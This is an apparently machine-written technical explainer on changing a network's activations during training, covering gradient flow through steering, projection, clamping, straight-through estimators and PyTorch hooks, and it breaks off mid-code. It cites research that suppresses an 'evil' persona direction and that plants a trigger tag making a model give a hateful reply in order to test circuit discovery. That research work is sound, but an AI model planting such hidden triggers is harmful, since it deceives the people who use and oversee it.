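# Changing a neural network's activations during training: getting the gradients right, tool support and research uses

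## What it means to change activations while a network trains

A neural network computes an output, such as a prediction of the next word, from an input, such as a passage of text. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and the finished model stores; they stay the same from one input to the next. Its *activations* are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often replace an activation with a different value before the rest of the network uses it, then look at how this affects the output. They usually call this replacement an *intervention*.

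Most interventions on activations happen after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A smaller body of work intervenes during training, so that the weights adapt to the altered network. The line of code that changes the activation may be the same in both cases, but during training the learning algorithm must also compute its updates for the altered network rather than the original one.

### How a transformer computes and learns

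Most current chat models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. The stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of the layer's attention heads and MLP (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). An *attention head* assigns a weight to each token position it can access and copies information from those positions according to those weights. The MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds after layer 20 reaches layer 21 in the same way as layer 20's own output.

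*A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the deep-learning library PyTorch, describes one training step. In the *forward pass*, the network computes its prediction. The *loss* is a single number measuring how far that prediction is from the right answer. The *backward pass* starts at the loss and works back through the operations, collecting the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Together these derivatives form the *gradient*. An optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

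PyTorch computes derivatives automatically. It records the operations of the forward pass in a graph and applies the chain rule along that graph, from the loss back to the weights. It builds a new graph for each forward pass, so an intervention can be present in one training step and absent in the next. PyTorch can differentiate an intervention only if it records the operations involved. Otherwise, gradients don't flow back through the intervention, and PyTorch may not raise an error.

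*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use less computation by keeping most weights frozen and updating only a few. One of them, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), learns the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices, called *adapters*. The frozen weights aren't updated, but backpropagation still passes derivatives through them to the adapters in earlier layers.

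### Four operations on one direction

Reading activations, changing them in a trained model, editing gradients and changing activations during training are easy to confuse, partly because all four can involve the same vector. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) includes all four. It studies Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion weights and 28 layers, and a direction in the model's residual stream associated with an "evil" manner of answering. This direction is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream, and the model tends to show more of the trait the further its activations lie along it.

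Finding the direction requires only *reading activations*, which changes neither the model's computation nor its weights. The model answers a set of questions twice, once after being told it is an evil assistant and once after being told it is a helpful one. A second model scores each answer for evil from 0 to 100, and Grant and colleagues keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores below 50. At each layer, they average the activations over the answers' tokens and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

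*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that turn a score computed from a network's activations into a training penalty or reward. If gradients flow through the score, training directly shapes the activations that produced it. If the researcher detaches the score, training only changes which outputs the model tends to produce. Both approaches change the training objective, not the forward computation, so later layers still receive the activations that earlier layers computed.

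Steering usually means *changing activations in a finished model*. As the model generates its answer, one adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength ε, to the residual stream h at some layer, so that the rest of the network works with h + εv. If v represents malice, for example, the answers become more malicious. Removing the vector restores the old behaviour because the weights haven't changed, and Ostermann and colleagues consider this reversibility one of the features that distinguish steering from fine-tuning. Steering adds to the original activation, while some other interventions replace it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) formally distinguishes steering and scaling from clamping (holding an activation at a prescribed value), patching (pasting in a value from another run) and zeroing.

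*Editing gradients* means altering the derivatives during the backward pass while leaving the forward pass, and therefore the prediction and the loss, unchanged. Grant and colleagues did this at every layer and every token, forcing the part of the gradient along the evil direction to take the sign that weakens the trait. After one epoch (one pass through the data) of training on malicious answers, the model had an average evil score of 0.5, against 90.0 for ordinary training. Forcing the opposite sign while training on harmless data gave a score of 97.7, against 0.0 for ordinary training. Editing the gradient along a random direction had almost no effect. Using the method for longer than an epoch made the model incoherent.

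*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) edits gradients for a different purpose, which is to make chosen data update only chosen parts of the network. It does this by multiplying the gradients by masks that depend on the training example. In a small model that compresses and reconstructs images of handwritten digits, this led the model to represent the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. Every forward pass still used the whole network.

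*Changing activations in the passes from which the weights learn* uses the steering formula again, this time during fine-tuning. Grant and colleagues add the evil vector to the output of layer 20, at every token position and with ε = 2, during three epochs of training on 4,681 malicious answers. The loss and its gradient are therefore computed on the altered network. Training updates only the LoRA adapters; the original weights and the vector stay fixed. The researchers remove the vector after training. The resulting model has an evil score of 33.3, compared with 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

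Changing activations during a training run is a training-time intervention only if the changed passes contribute to a weight update. A researcher who pauses a run, steers the model for an hour to see how it behaves, and then resumes training has intervened on a snapshot, because the steered passes produced no weight updates.

### Proper gradient propagation

Gradients propagate correctly through an intervention when each trainable weight receives the derivative of the *changed* network's loss with respect to that weight, except where the researcher has deliberately blocked part of that derivative.

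A network with two weights shows what can go wrong. The activation is h = a·x and the output is b·h, with x = 1, a = 2 and b = 3. The target is 10 and the loss is half the squared error. Unmodified, the network outputs 6. Adding 2 to h before b multiplies it raises the output to 12, overshooting the target.

| Computation | Output | Loss | Derivative for a | Derivative for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
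| No intervention | 6 | 8 | −12 | −8 |
| 2 added to h, derivative carried through | 12 | 2 | +6 | +8 |
| 2 added to h, result treated as a constant | 12 | 2 | 0 | +8 |

The optimizer moves each weight against its derivative, so ordinary training would raise both weights, while training on the changed network should lower both. If the software treats the changed activation as a constant, the output, the loss and the gradient for b are still correct, but a receives no gradient. Checking only that the intervention took effect in the forward pass will not reveal this error. Another mistake is to change the activation in one pass and take the gradient from another, unchanged pass, which gives −12 and −8, the derivatives for the original network.

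In the Qwen experiment, the adapters in layers 1 to 20 are *upstream* of the change, like a, so their gradients must pass back through the altered residual stream. The adapters in the remaining eight layers are *downstream*, like b. Adding a fixed vector leaves the derivatives passing back through it unchanged, so the gradients should still reach the upstream adapters. But if an implementation blocked gradients at layer 20, the adapters in the first twenty layers would not train. The other eight layers of adapters could still lower the loss, so the training curve could look normal.

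Researchers sometimes block gradients deliberately. PyTorch's `detach` function makes the backward pass treat a value as a constant, and Cloud and colleagues use it to build their masks. They mix each activation with a detached copy of itself, which keeps its value the same but reduces the gradient to the share the mask lets through. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) at one point gave the second layer of a two-layer transformer first-layer results from an already trained network, so gradients reached only the second layer. They wanted this because the first layer was standing in for a component that had finished learning, whereas the same zero gradient in the Qwen model's upstream adapters would be a bug.

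### The 2024 remark about tools

The phrase "proper propagation of gradients" comes from the same April 2024 paper by Singh and colleagues. They were studying how small transformers acquire *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. They wanted to hold parts of the computation fixed throughout training, so they wrote their own library in JAX, a framework for numerical computing.

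In their survey of related work, Singh and colleagues name three existing tools, TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene, all of which run on PyTorch. They grant that researchers can use these tools to study and manipulate activations in saved models, and in some cases to intervene on gradients. But they write that it was "unclear if any of these frameworks can be used to manipulate activations during training", at least "with proper propagation of gradients", and they call that ability "a crucial and unique feature" of their own library.

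This doubt did not come from a test, and it concerned the libraries as they stood in the spring of 2024. There was already some reason to question it, because *pyvene* (2024), which had introduced that library a month earlier, includes an example in which a gradient update runs through an intervention. However, the example trains only the intervention, a module that searches the activations for a meaningful subspace, and not the language model around it. The concession about gradients also settles little. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) demonstrates edits to the gradients of a model's computations, but being able to edit a gradient by hand doesn't show that the model's own weights get the right gradient when an activation has changed. Checking that requires running the code and comparing the gradients.

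### Why the timing matters

Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static. Intervening on such a model tests whether a component matters to the output with the current weights. In their example, switching off an induction head in the final model shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights). It does not show whether the formation of the circuit gave the model the ability in the first place.

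Repeating the test on many checkpoints shows how a network develops, but not what drives that development. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes saved checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion weights, extracts a trait direction from each and steers that same checkpoint with it. This can date the point at which a usable direction appears, but none of the weights were learned under steering. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a quantity tracked across checkpoints remains a correlational measure of learning, even if each measurement involves switching something off, because its growth may or may not be driving the growth of anything else. To find out, one has to fix the quantity while the network learns and see whether the rest of the network learns differently. However, a network trained this way may have solved the task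 in a way that the ordinary one never would.

Steering a finished model affects it only while the steering vector is applied. Researchers who want to shape a model, and not only explain it, intervene on its activations during training so that the effect persists in the weights. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering into reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, for this purpose.

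The lasting effect of steering during training can differ from its immediate effect. Adding the evil vector to the finished Qwen model makes its answers worse, but adding it during fine-tuning on malicious data and then removing it leaves the model far less malicious than fine-tuning on that data alone would. Evidence from Grant and colleagues suggests that part of the reason is the overshoot seen in the two-weight network. The vector supplies more of the trait than the training answers require, so the gradient along that direction changes sign and the weights learn to counteract the vector.

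## Decide what the gradient should do at the changed activation

Unlike adding a fixed vector, most interventions change the gradient that passes back through them. They can shrink it, remove a direction from it, send it into a different forward pass or stop it. Any of these can be right. The effect on the gradient follows from the intervention's formula, so a researcher can work it out on paper before writing code.

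### The chain rule at an intervention

Suppose an intervention replaces a network's activation h with h′ = g(h) before the later layers use it. Two quantities determine the gradient that reaches h.

One is the error at the changed activation, δ = ∂L/∂h′, where L is the loss. This is the derivative with respect to the value that the later layers receive, so it has to come from a forward pass in which the intervention is active. The other is the *Jacobian* of g, the matrix J whose entry in row i and column j is ∂h′ᵢ/∂hⱼ, or how much the i-th entry of the changed activation moves when the j-th entry of the original moves. A small change in hⱼ can affect the loss through every entry of h′, and the chain rule adds up these effects:

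∂L/∂hⱼ = Σᵢ (∂h′ᵢ/∂hⱼ) δᵢ, or in matrix form, ∂L/∂h = Jᵀδ.

Backpropagation then carries this gradient from h to the upstream weights as usual. The gradients of the downstream weights depend on h′ and δ, but not on J. Interventions on a transformer are usually applied to each token position separately, in which case the rule holds at each position.

A small example network has four weights. Two upstream weights, 2 and 1, multiply the input, 1, to give the activation h = (2, 1). Two downstream weights, both 1, multiply the two entries of h, and the output is the sum of the products, 3. The target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error. The direction of interest is v = (1, 0), so the first entry of h is the amount of v in the activation.

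In this network, δ is always (output − 5) times (1, 1), and the gradient for the downstream weights is (output − 5) times h′. Because the input is 1, the gradient for the upstream weights equals the gradient that reaches h. Without an intervention, that gradient is (−2, −2) and the gradient for the downstream weights is (−4, −2), so training raises all four weights.

### Adding and scaling

If g(h) = h + εv with a fixed v, then J is the identity matrix and the gradient at h is δ. The intervention still affects learning, because δ is evaluated at h′ instead of h. Adding 2v gives h′ = (4, 1) and an output of 5, so the loss and every gradient are zero. Adding the vector has made the change that the upstream weights would otherwise have learned. Adding 3v gives an output of 6 and a gradient of (1, 1), so training lowers the upstream weights, which counteracts v.

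If the downstream weights are frozen and the upstream weights train with 3v added until the loss is zero, the upstream weights end at 1.5 and 0.5. Without the vector, the network then outputs 2, down from 3 before training. Both weights fall by the same amount, even though the vector raised only the first entry, because the output depends equally on both entries. Training that compensates for an added vector can therefore also change the activation in other directions.

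There is a simple way to find the strength at which the push reverses. When the same vector is added at every token position t, Grant and colleagues point out, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v.

So the loss, as a function of ε, has its minimum where the summed gradient along v changes sign. In the four-weight network, the loss is ½(ε − 2)², which is lowest at ε = 2. For a language model, a researcher can find the minimum by running the training data through the untrained model at several strengths, as Grant and colleagues did when they measured the reversal. Gradients at individual positions can still have either sign at the minimum, because the formula is a sum over positions.

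Scaling is different because the Jacobian of g(h) = ch is c times the identity, so the gradient is also multiplied by c. Halving h gives an output of 1.5 and raises the error to (−3.5, −3.5), but the gradient passed to the upstream weights is only (−1.75, −1.75), slightly smaller than without the intervention. No gradient passes through when c = 0, and a negative c reverses the gradient's sign, which is correct because raising h then lowers h′.

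Steering code sometimes mixes the two operations by making the added vector proportional to the length of the activation, as in h′ = h + α‖h‖v. Because the length depends on h, the gradient at h gains an extra term, α(v · δ)h/‖h‖. To make the vector act as a fixed offset, a researcher can detach the length or use a constant measured beforehand.

### Projecting a direction out

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) fine-tunes a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on harmful advice while removing a small subspace from its residual stream. At each of three layers, a hook replaces the activation h with h − QQᵀh at every token position in every training pass. The matrix Q at each layer has up to four columns, which span the subspace and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles to one another. The operation therefore removes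 at most four of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions at each layer.

The Jacobian is I − QQᵀ, which equals its own transpose. The gradient at h is therefore δ − QQᵀδ, which has no component in the subspace removed from the activation. Nadaf calls this a hard constraint, to distinguish it from a penalty. The loss has no term for keeping the model out of the subspace, so there is no coefficient to tune.

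Projecting v out of the example gives h′ = (0, 1), an output of 1 and an error of (−4, −4). The upstream weights receive a gradient of (0, −4). The first entry is zero because changing the first weight could not affect the output. The downstream weights also receive (0, −4), but their first entry is zero because the first weight now multiplies zero.

A *straight-through* approach applies the projection in the forward pass but treats it as the identity in the backward pass. The output is still 1, but the upstream gradient is (−4, −4), so the first weight rises along with the second even though this has no effect on the loss. If the downstream weights are frozen and training continues until the loss is zero, the upstream weights end at 6 and 5. Training was meant to keep v out of the network, but it has tripled the amount of v in h, and the output jumps to 11 when the projection is removed.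 With the correct gradient, the weights end at 2 and 5, and the output without the projection is 7. It isn't 5 because training optimised only the projected network, and removing the projection restores the original 2 units of v.

Layers after the hook can write into the subspace again, so projecting it out at one layer does not keep it out of the rest of the model. The projection formula also only works for orthonormal columns. With v = (2, 0) instead of the unit vector (1, 0), it turns h = (2, 1) into (−6, 1) rather than (0, 1).

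A researcher can also hold the component at a nonzero value by adding a constant after projecting. The Jacobian stays the same and only δ changes. For example, holding the first entry at 5 gives an output of 6 and an upstream gradient of (0, 1).

### Clamped and copied values

Clamping all of h to a constant makes J zero. If the constant is (4, 0), the output is 4, the upstream weights get no gradient and the downstream weights get (−4, 0). Training therefore changes only the downstream weights, fitting them to the value the researcher chose.

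Clamping one component of a transformer blocks only part of the gradient to earlier layers. After a layer's attention heads, the residual stream is r + a₁(r) + a₂(r) + …, where r is the stream before them and each a is one head's output. Its Jacobian is the identity plus one term for each head. Clamping a₁ to a constant deletes only that head's term. The clamped head's weights get no gradient, but earlier layers still receive gradients through the other heads and through r itself. To stop all upstream learning, the researcher has to clamp the whole stream or freeze the upstream weights.

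Within a head, the choice of which value to clamp also determines which weights can learn. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues clamped only the attention pattern of one first-layer head in their two-layer transformer, so that the head always attended to the previous token. A head's query and key weights affect its output only through the attention pattern, so those weights received no gradient. The weights that determine what the head copies could still learn, as could the other seven heads in the layer.

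Some interventions paste in an activation from another run. Whether that counts as a clamp depends on where the value came from and whether the code detaches it. Suppose the four-weight network runs on a second input, 2, which gives h = (4, 2). The researcher pastes this h into the run on input 1 and keeps the target at 5, so the output is 6 and the error at h is (1, 1). The original h gets no gradient because the network no longer uses it. But the pasted value came from the same upstream weights, so they receive a gradient of (2, 2) through the run on input 2 unless the code detaches the value, in which case they receive none.

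The attached version trains the upstream weights to produce values that work in another context. The detached version treats those values as constants and trains only the weights that use them. If only the part of the activation in a subspace is pasted, the part of the gradient δ in that subspace goes to the run that supplied the value, and the rest goes to the original run.

Singh and colleagues' most elaborate clamp needs the attached version. They run two forward passes to imitate a network whose first layer is already perfect. In the first pass, the second layer receives an idealised first-layer output, and they store the attention patterns it computes. In the second pass, the second layer reads the original tokens but uses the stored patterns, and this pass produces the prediction. The second layer's query and key weights affect the prediction only through the stored patterns, so detaching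 the patterns would leave those weights untrained. The experiment was partly about how those weights learn.

### Learned interventions

If the intervention g has its own parameters φ, they receive the gradient (∂g/∂φ)ᵀδ, while the upstream weights still receive Jᵀδ. For example, if ε in h + εv is learnable and starts at zero, its gradient is −2, so it rises towards 2.

If the network's weights train at the same time as the intervention, each learns part of the correction to the same error. When ε and the two upstream weights all learn at the same rate, each ends up supplying two thirds of a unit, so removing ε afterwards lowers the output from 5 to 4⅓. Removing a learned intervention removes the part of the correction it learned, so freezing either the weights or the intervention usually makes the result easier to interpret.

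Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, freeze the model and train only the intervention, an adapter that computes non-negative numbers, called latents, from its input at each token. The adapter keeps the k largest latents, sets the others to zero, and adds one learned vector for each latent it kept, multiplied by that latent's value. Masiak and colleagues describe the result as a set of conditional steering vectors, because training determines both when to add each vector and its direction.

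### Thresholds, top-k and straight-through estimators

When a layer keeps only its k largest values, a latent just below the cut has no effect on the output, so its exact gradient is zero, even though a slightly higher value would have brought it into use. Addition and projection don't have this problem. With k = 1 in the four-weight network, h = (2, 1) becomes (2, 0) and the gradient at h is (−3, 0), so the second weight gets no gradient, however useful it might be. The problem is worse for thresholds, because a gate that outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump.

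The usual remedy is the *straight-through estimator*, which applies the hard threshold in the forward pass and then backpropagates as though the threshold were the identity function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) describe it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

The straight-through estimator can help with a threshold, even though it went wrong with the projection. If the first upstream weight is changed to −0.5 and the first entry of h goes through a threshold, the gate is closed, h′ is (0, 1), the output is 1 and the loss is 8. The exact upstream gradient is (0, −4), and the straight-through version is (−4, −4). With the straight-through gradient, the first weight rises, and once it passes zero the gate opens and the loss drops to 4.5, even if the other weights haven't moved.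 This works because the threshold's output is constant nearby but jumps further away, and the estimator moves the weight towards that jump. A projection's output has no such jump because it stays constant along v at every distance.

The estimate is only approximate, since it uses a derivative of −4 in place of the actual change of −3.5. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains more generally that, for random discrete choices, the estimator's average is a first-order approximation of the true gradient. Bengio and colleagues note that the estimator has the right sign for a single layer of gates, but not necessarily when the gradient passes back through more hidden layers.

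The term "straight-through estimator" is ambiguous, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Some authors use it for the crude replacement of a hard function by the identity, others for an estimator derived for neurons that switch on at random. Other variants replace the hard function's derivative with that of a smooth curve. *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), for example, multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a gate is open. Bengio and colleagues tried that factor and got better results without it.

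Evidence for the estimator is mixed. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 2,000 gates. Its error rate was 1.39%, against 1.60% for gates that ordinary backpropagation could train and 1.89% for an unbiased estimator. But *MuProp* (2015) reports that a different unbiased estimator does significantly better on certain tasks. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks that used the identity version in a hidden layer stayed below about 93% accuracy, while networks that used another estimator in that layer exceeded 98%. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) proves guarantees for the identity version, but only for a two-layer network with a particular loss.

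Masiak and colleagues tested whether their top-k adapter needed an estimator at all. Their standard version multiplies the latents by

m + m̃ − stopgrad(m̃),

where m is the hard mask of ones and zeros and m̃ is a smooth version of it. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so the adapter uses exactly m. In the backward pass stopgrad(m̃) is a constant, so gradients also flow through m̃ and can reach latents outside the top k. The alternative was the hard mask alone, with its exact gradient.

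They trained each version twice, on data that taught a small Gemma model to give a fixed hateful reply whenever a trigger tag appeared. The standard version, which uses the smooth mask, gave the reply to 96.6% and 99.2% of triggered prompts in its two runs, and the plain mask version to 95.0% and 99.7%. Of 448 latents, the smooth mask left 7 and 4 that were never selected, compared with 5 and 2 for the plain mask. Two runs per version is limited evidence, but it suggests trying the exact gradient first and adding an estimator only if parts of the intervention get stuck.

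### Changing only one pass

Stop-gradient makes it possible to separate what an intervention does to the computation from what it does to the gradient. For any g, there are two constructions:

- *Forward-only*: h + stopgrad(g(h) − h). The later layers receive g(h), but the backward pass treats the intervention as the identity. This is the straight-through construction.
- *Backward-only*: g(h) + stopgrad(h − g(h)). The later layers receive the original h, but the gradient passes through the Jacobian of g.

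For the projection, the four possible combinations give four different results.

| Version of the projection | Output | Gradient at h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (−2, −2) |
| Forward and backward | 1 | (0, −4) |
| Forward-only | 1 | (−4, −4) |
| Backward-only | 3 | (0, −2) |

A forward-only run shows what the weights learn from the changed network's errors when the gradient keeps the part that the intervention would normally block. The Jacobian of adding a constant vector is the identity, so the forward-only version of that intervention is the same as the ordinary one, and the backward-only version does nothing.

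A backward-only run changes the learning signal but not the forward computation, so it can show whether the changed signal matters on its own. Grant and colleagues' gradient edits along the "evil" direction are an example. In the four-weight network, gradient descent would move h along (2, 2), and forcing the first entry to weaken v changes this to (−2, 2). No fixed function g has that effect, because the edit depends on the gradient's sign, so the code has to edit the gradient directly.

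They also tried removing the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer (the backward-only projection in the table), but this made almost no difference. The evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training.

Why didn't removing the signal stop the learning? A likely part of the answer is that the gradient at an activation is not the same as the change that training produces in it. Training changes weights, and in a transformer those weights serve every token position and many directions at once. Grant and colleagues derive the change in the activation at position t after one small step of gradient descent:

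Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ MₜMₛᵀ (∂L/∂hₛ),

where η is the learning rate, s runs over all token positions and Mₜ is the matrix of derivatives of hₜ with respect to the upstream weights. In the four-weight network MₜMₛᵀ is the identity, so h moves exactly against its gradient. In general, the matrices mix directions and positions, and a gradient with no component along v can still move the activation along v. When Grant and colleagues compared the two quantities in Qwen, they pointed in broadly similar directions but were clearly not the same.

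Backward-only methods can also control where a network stores what it learns. Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing, the masking method of Cloud and colleagues, to let examples with the trigger tag update only a few chosen latents in each adapter, while all other examples updated every latent. They therefore knew roughly where the triggered behaviour was in these models and could test their search method, which largely found it there.

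### Projecting an activation or a weight gradient

Removing a direction from the activations can have a different effect from preventing the weights from moving along it, and Nadaf tried both. The second method leaves the forward pass unchanged and filters the gradient of the adapter matrices that write to the residual stream, replacing ∇B with (I − UUᵀ)∇B, where the columns of U span the unwanted subspace.

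In the four-weight network, this filter changes the upstream gradient from (−2, −2) to (0, −2) and leaves the downstream gradient at (−4, −2). The first upstream weight can't increase the amount of v in h, but h already contains 2 units of it, and training raises the first downstream weight, which increases their effect on the output. Under the activation projection, that downstream weight received no gradient. The same can happen in a language model. Its frozen weights still write along the direction, other trainable weights can change how much they write, and later layers can learn to rely on it more. In Nadaf's experiments, the activation projection prevented the unwanted behaviour and the gradient filter did not, although the two methods trained different sets of adapters.

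Another weakness of filtering the gradient is that the optimizer can reintroduce the component that was removed. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step separately, and its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. For example, the filtered gradient (2, −1, −1) has no component along the direction (1, 1, 1), but the vector of its signs, (1, −1, −1), does. To detect this problem, Nadaf logged how much of each actual update fell inside the subspace. Anyone who needs a strict guarantee should filter the update itself, after the optimizer has computed it.

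### Choosing an intervention

The table gives the gradient that reaches the original activation, with δ standing for the error at the value the later layers receive.

| Intervention | Forward effect | Gradient upstream | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | Shifts the activation | δ, unchanged | To supply some of a direction so that the weights learn less of it, or learn to counteract it |
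| Scale by c | Shrinks, enlarges or reverses the activation | cδ | To weaken or strengthen a component while it goes on learning |
| Project out a subspace | Removes the subspace at that layer | δ without the subspace | To train a network that cannot use the subspace there |
| Clamp to a constant | Fixes the value | None through the clamped value | To see how the rest of the network learns when one part is already in place |
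| Paste from another run, attached | Replaces the value | None to the original run; δ to the run that supplied the value | To train activations that also work in another context |
| Paste from another run, detached | Replaces the value | None | To train only the weights that use the pasted value |
| Learned intervention | Depends on its parameters | Jᵀδ, plus a gradient for the parameters | To let training find the change |
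| Threshold or top-k, exact gradient | Switches values on or off | None where the function is flat | As the first thing to try with hard choices |
| Threshold or top-k, straight-through | The same | An approximation | When switches get stuck and a larger change could free them |
| Forward-only version | The same as the full intervention | δ, unchanged | To test the effect of the changed errors without the intervention's own Jacobian |
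| Backward-only version | None | Jᵀδ | To test the learning signal while the computation stays the same |

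## Write the intervention into the training loop

A formula for the intervention leaves open where in the network and at which tokens to apply it, what vector or value to use, which weights to train, and whether to keep the intervention on during evaluation. Most of these choices take a line or two of code, but they can determine whether the method works.

### Site, layer and token positions

Researchers usually add or remove a direction in the residual stream, because every later layer reads from it. They can change one attention head's contribution by editing its output before it is added to the stream. Editing the head's attention pattern changes which tokens the head copies from, but not what it copies from each.

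You can easily pick a neighbouring site by mistake. In most transformer code, a layer's output is the residual stream after that layer, while the output of the MLP inside it is only what the MLP adds to the stream. Adding a fixed vector at either site has the same effect on later layers, because the stream is a sum. But projecting a direction out of the MLP's output removes only the MLP's contribution along that direction and leaves what earlier layers added.

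Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, intervened at the layer just past the middle, following a rule of thumb from work on finished models. In the version that generally worked best, they rotated each activation slightly towards a direction computed for that prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 59.1% to 64.1%. At the same layer, 15, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.8%, although intervening at layer 10, 13 or 19 beat ordinary fine-tuning. For a new model, they suggest training for a quarter of an epoch at each candidate layer and comparing the results on 500 held-out training examples.

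No layers remain to process a vector added at the last layer, so it can only make some words more likely than others. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze two language models and used reinforcement learning to train a single added vector, at a different layer in each run. The vector improved accuracy on maths problems at most layers. But in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector worked largely by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt instead gave about three quarters of the gain.

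Grant and colleagues intervene at every token position, as does Nadaf. Chen and colleagues intervene only on the answer, arguing that a change to the prompt would corrupt its encoding without contributing to the loss. This is only partly right, because answer tokens attend to the prompt, so a change there affects the loss through them. "Answer positions" also needs a precise definition, because the activation at the last prompt token predicts the first answer token. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, warns against adding the vector to padding, the filler tokens that make the texts in a batch equally long. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models while they reason, changes the activation only at paragraph breaks, and in its smallest model only from the 256th generated token onwards.

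### The vector or target value

Most added vectors are differences between average activations, like Grant and colleagues' evil vector. The researcher should compute them from the starting model's activations at the site where the code will add them. Chen and colleagues take the average activation over the reference answer and subtract the average over the model's own answer. They either keep one vector per prompt or average them into one for the whole dataset. They compute the vectors once, before training, so the direction does not shift as the weights change.

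Strengths from different papers are rarely comparable. Chen and colleagues set the strength of the shared vector to 0.5, which adds half the measured difference. *VSPO* normalises its vector first and uses strengths of up to 0.3. In *VERS*, a strength of 1 adds a vector of the same length as the activation. The best strength also depends on the form of the operation. Chen and colleagues' rotation worked best at 0.1, and accuracy fell to zero at 1.0.

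A clamp needs a target value. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) found the neurons whose activations best indicate that a concept is present, then set each one to its average value in sentences that contain the concept. They did this in trained models, but the same averages could serve as targets during training. Researchers can sometimes specify the target directly, as Singh and colleagues did for their previous-token head. They chose not to use a first layer from a trained network because the second layer learned much faster when the two networks had started from the same random weights.

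### What trains, and when the intervention is on

The optimizer updates only the parameters the researcher gives it. Chen and colleagues train LoRA adapters and keep the vectors fixed. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead train one vector per layer and freeze all the original weights.

The intervention has to be on during the forward pass that produces the loss. It should stay on until the backward pass finishes, because some training setups save memory by recomputing activations during that pass.

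Whether to keep the intervention on during evaluation depends on what is being tested. If the aim is to put a lasting effect into the weights, the result with the intervention off is the one that matters. Chen and colleagues found that leaving the vector on at test time made their trained models worse, even though it matched the training conditions. Their explanation is that the vector had supplied the style and format of the reference answers, leaving the weights to learn the rest. In support of this, they found that training with the vector shifted the activations almost at right angles to it, whereas ordinary training shifted them partly along it.

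A clamp usually needs to stay on during evaluation. If a head's attention pattern was fixed throughout training, its query and key weights were never trained, so the network may fail without the clamp. Evaluating with and without the intervention takes little extra work and shows how much the network still depends on it.

### A forward hook

PyTorch lets the user attach a function, called a *hook*, to any module of a model. A forward hook runs each time the module has computed its output, and if the function returns a value, PyTorch uses that value as the output instead. This version adds a fixed vector `v` to the residual stream after the twentieth layer:

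```python
state = {"on": False, "mask": None}

def hook(module, inputs, output):
    if not state["on"]:
        return None                        # keep the original output
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    h_new = h + eps * state["mask"] * v    # a new tensor
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (h_new, *output[1:])
    return h_new

# Python counts layers from 0
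handle = model.layers[19].register_forward_hook(hook)

for batch in data:
    state["mask"] = batch.position_mask.unsqueeze(-1)
    state["on"] = True
    loss = loss_fn(model(batch.tokens), batch.targets)
    loss.backward()
    state["on"] = False
    optimizer.step()
    optimizer.zero_grad()

handle.remove()
```

The mask is 1 at each token position to change and 0 elsewhere. The hook builds a new tensor instead of overwriting `h` because the backward pass may still need the original values. Gradients pass through the addition back to the first twenty layers. Using a projection instead changes only the line that computes `h_new`.

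### An inserted layer

The intervention can also be part of the model. Johnson (2024), in *Penzai + Treescope*, describes a JAX library that represents a model as a nested data structure, with a separate object for almost every step of the computation. The user selects a place in the structure and inserts a new layer there. In simplified form:

```python
class AddVector(Layer):
    def __call__(self, h, **side_inputs):
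        return h + self.eps * self.v

changed = (pz.select(model)
    .at_instances_of(TransformerBlock)
    .pick_nth_selected(19)
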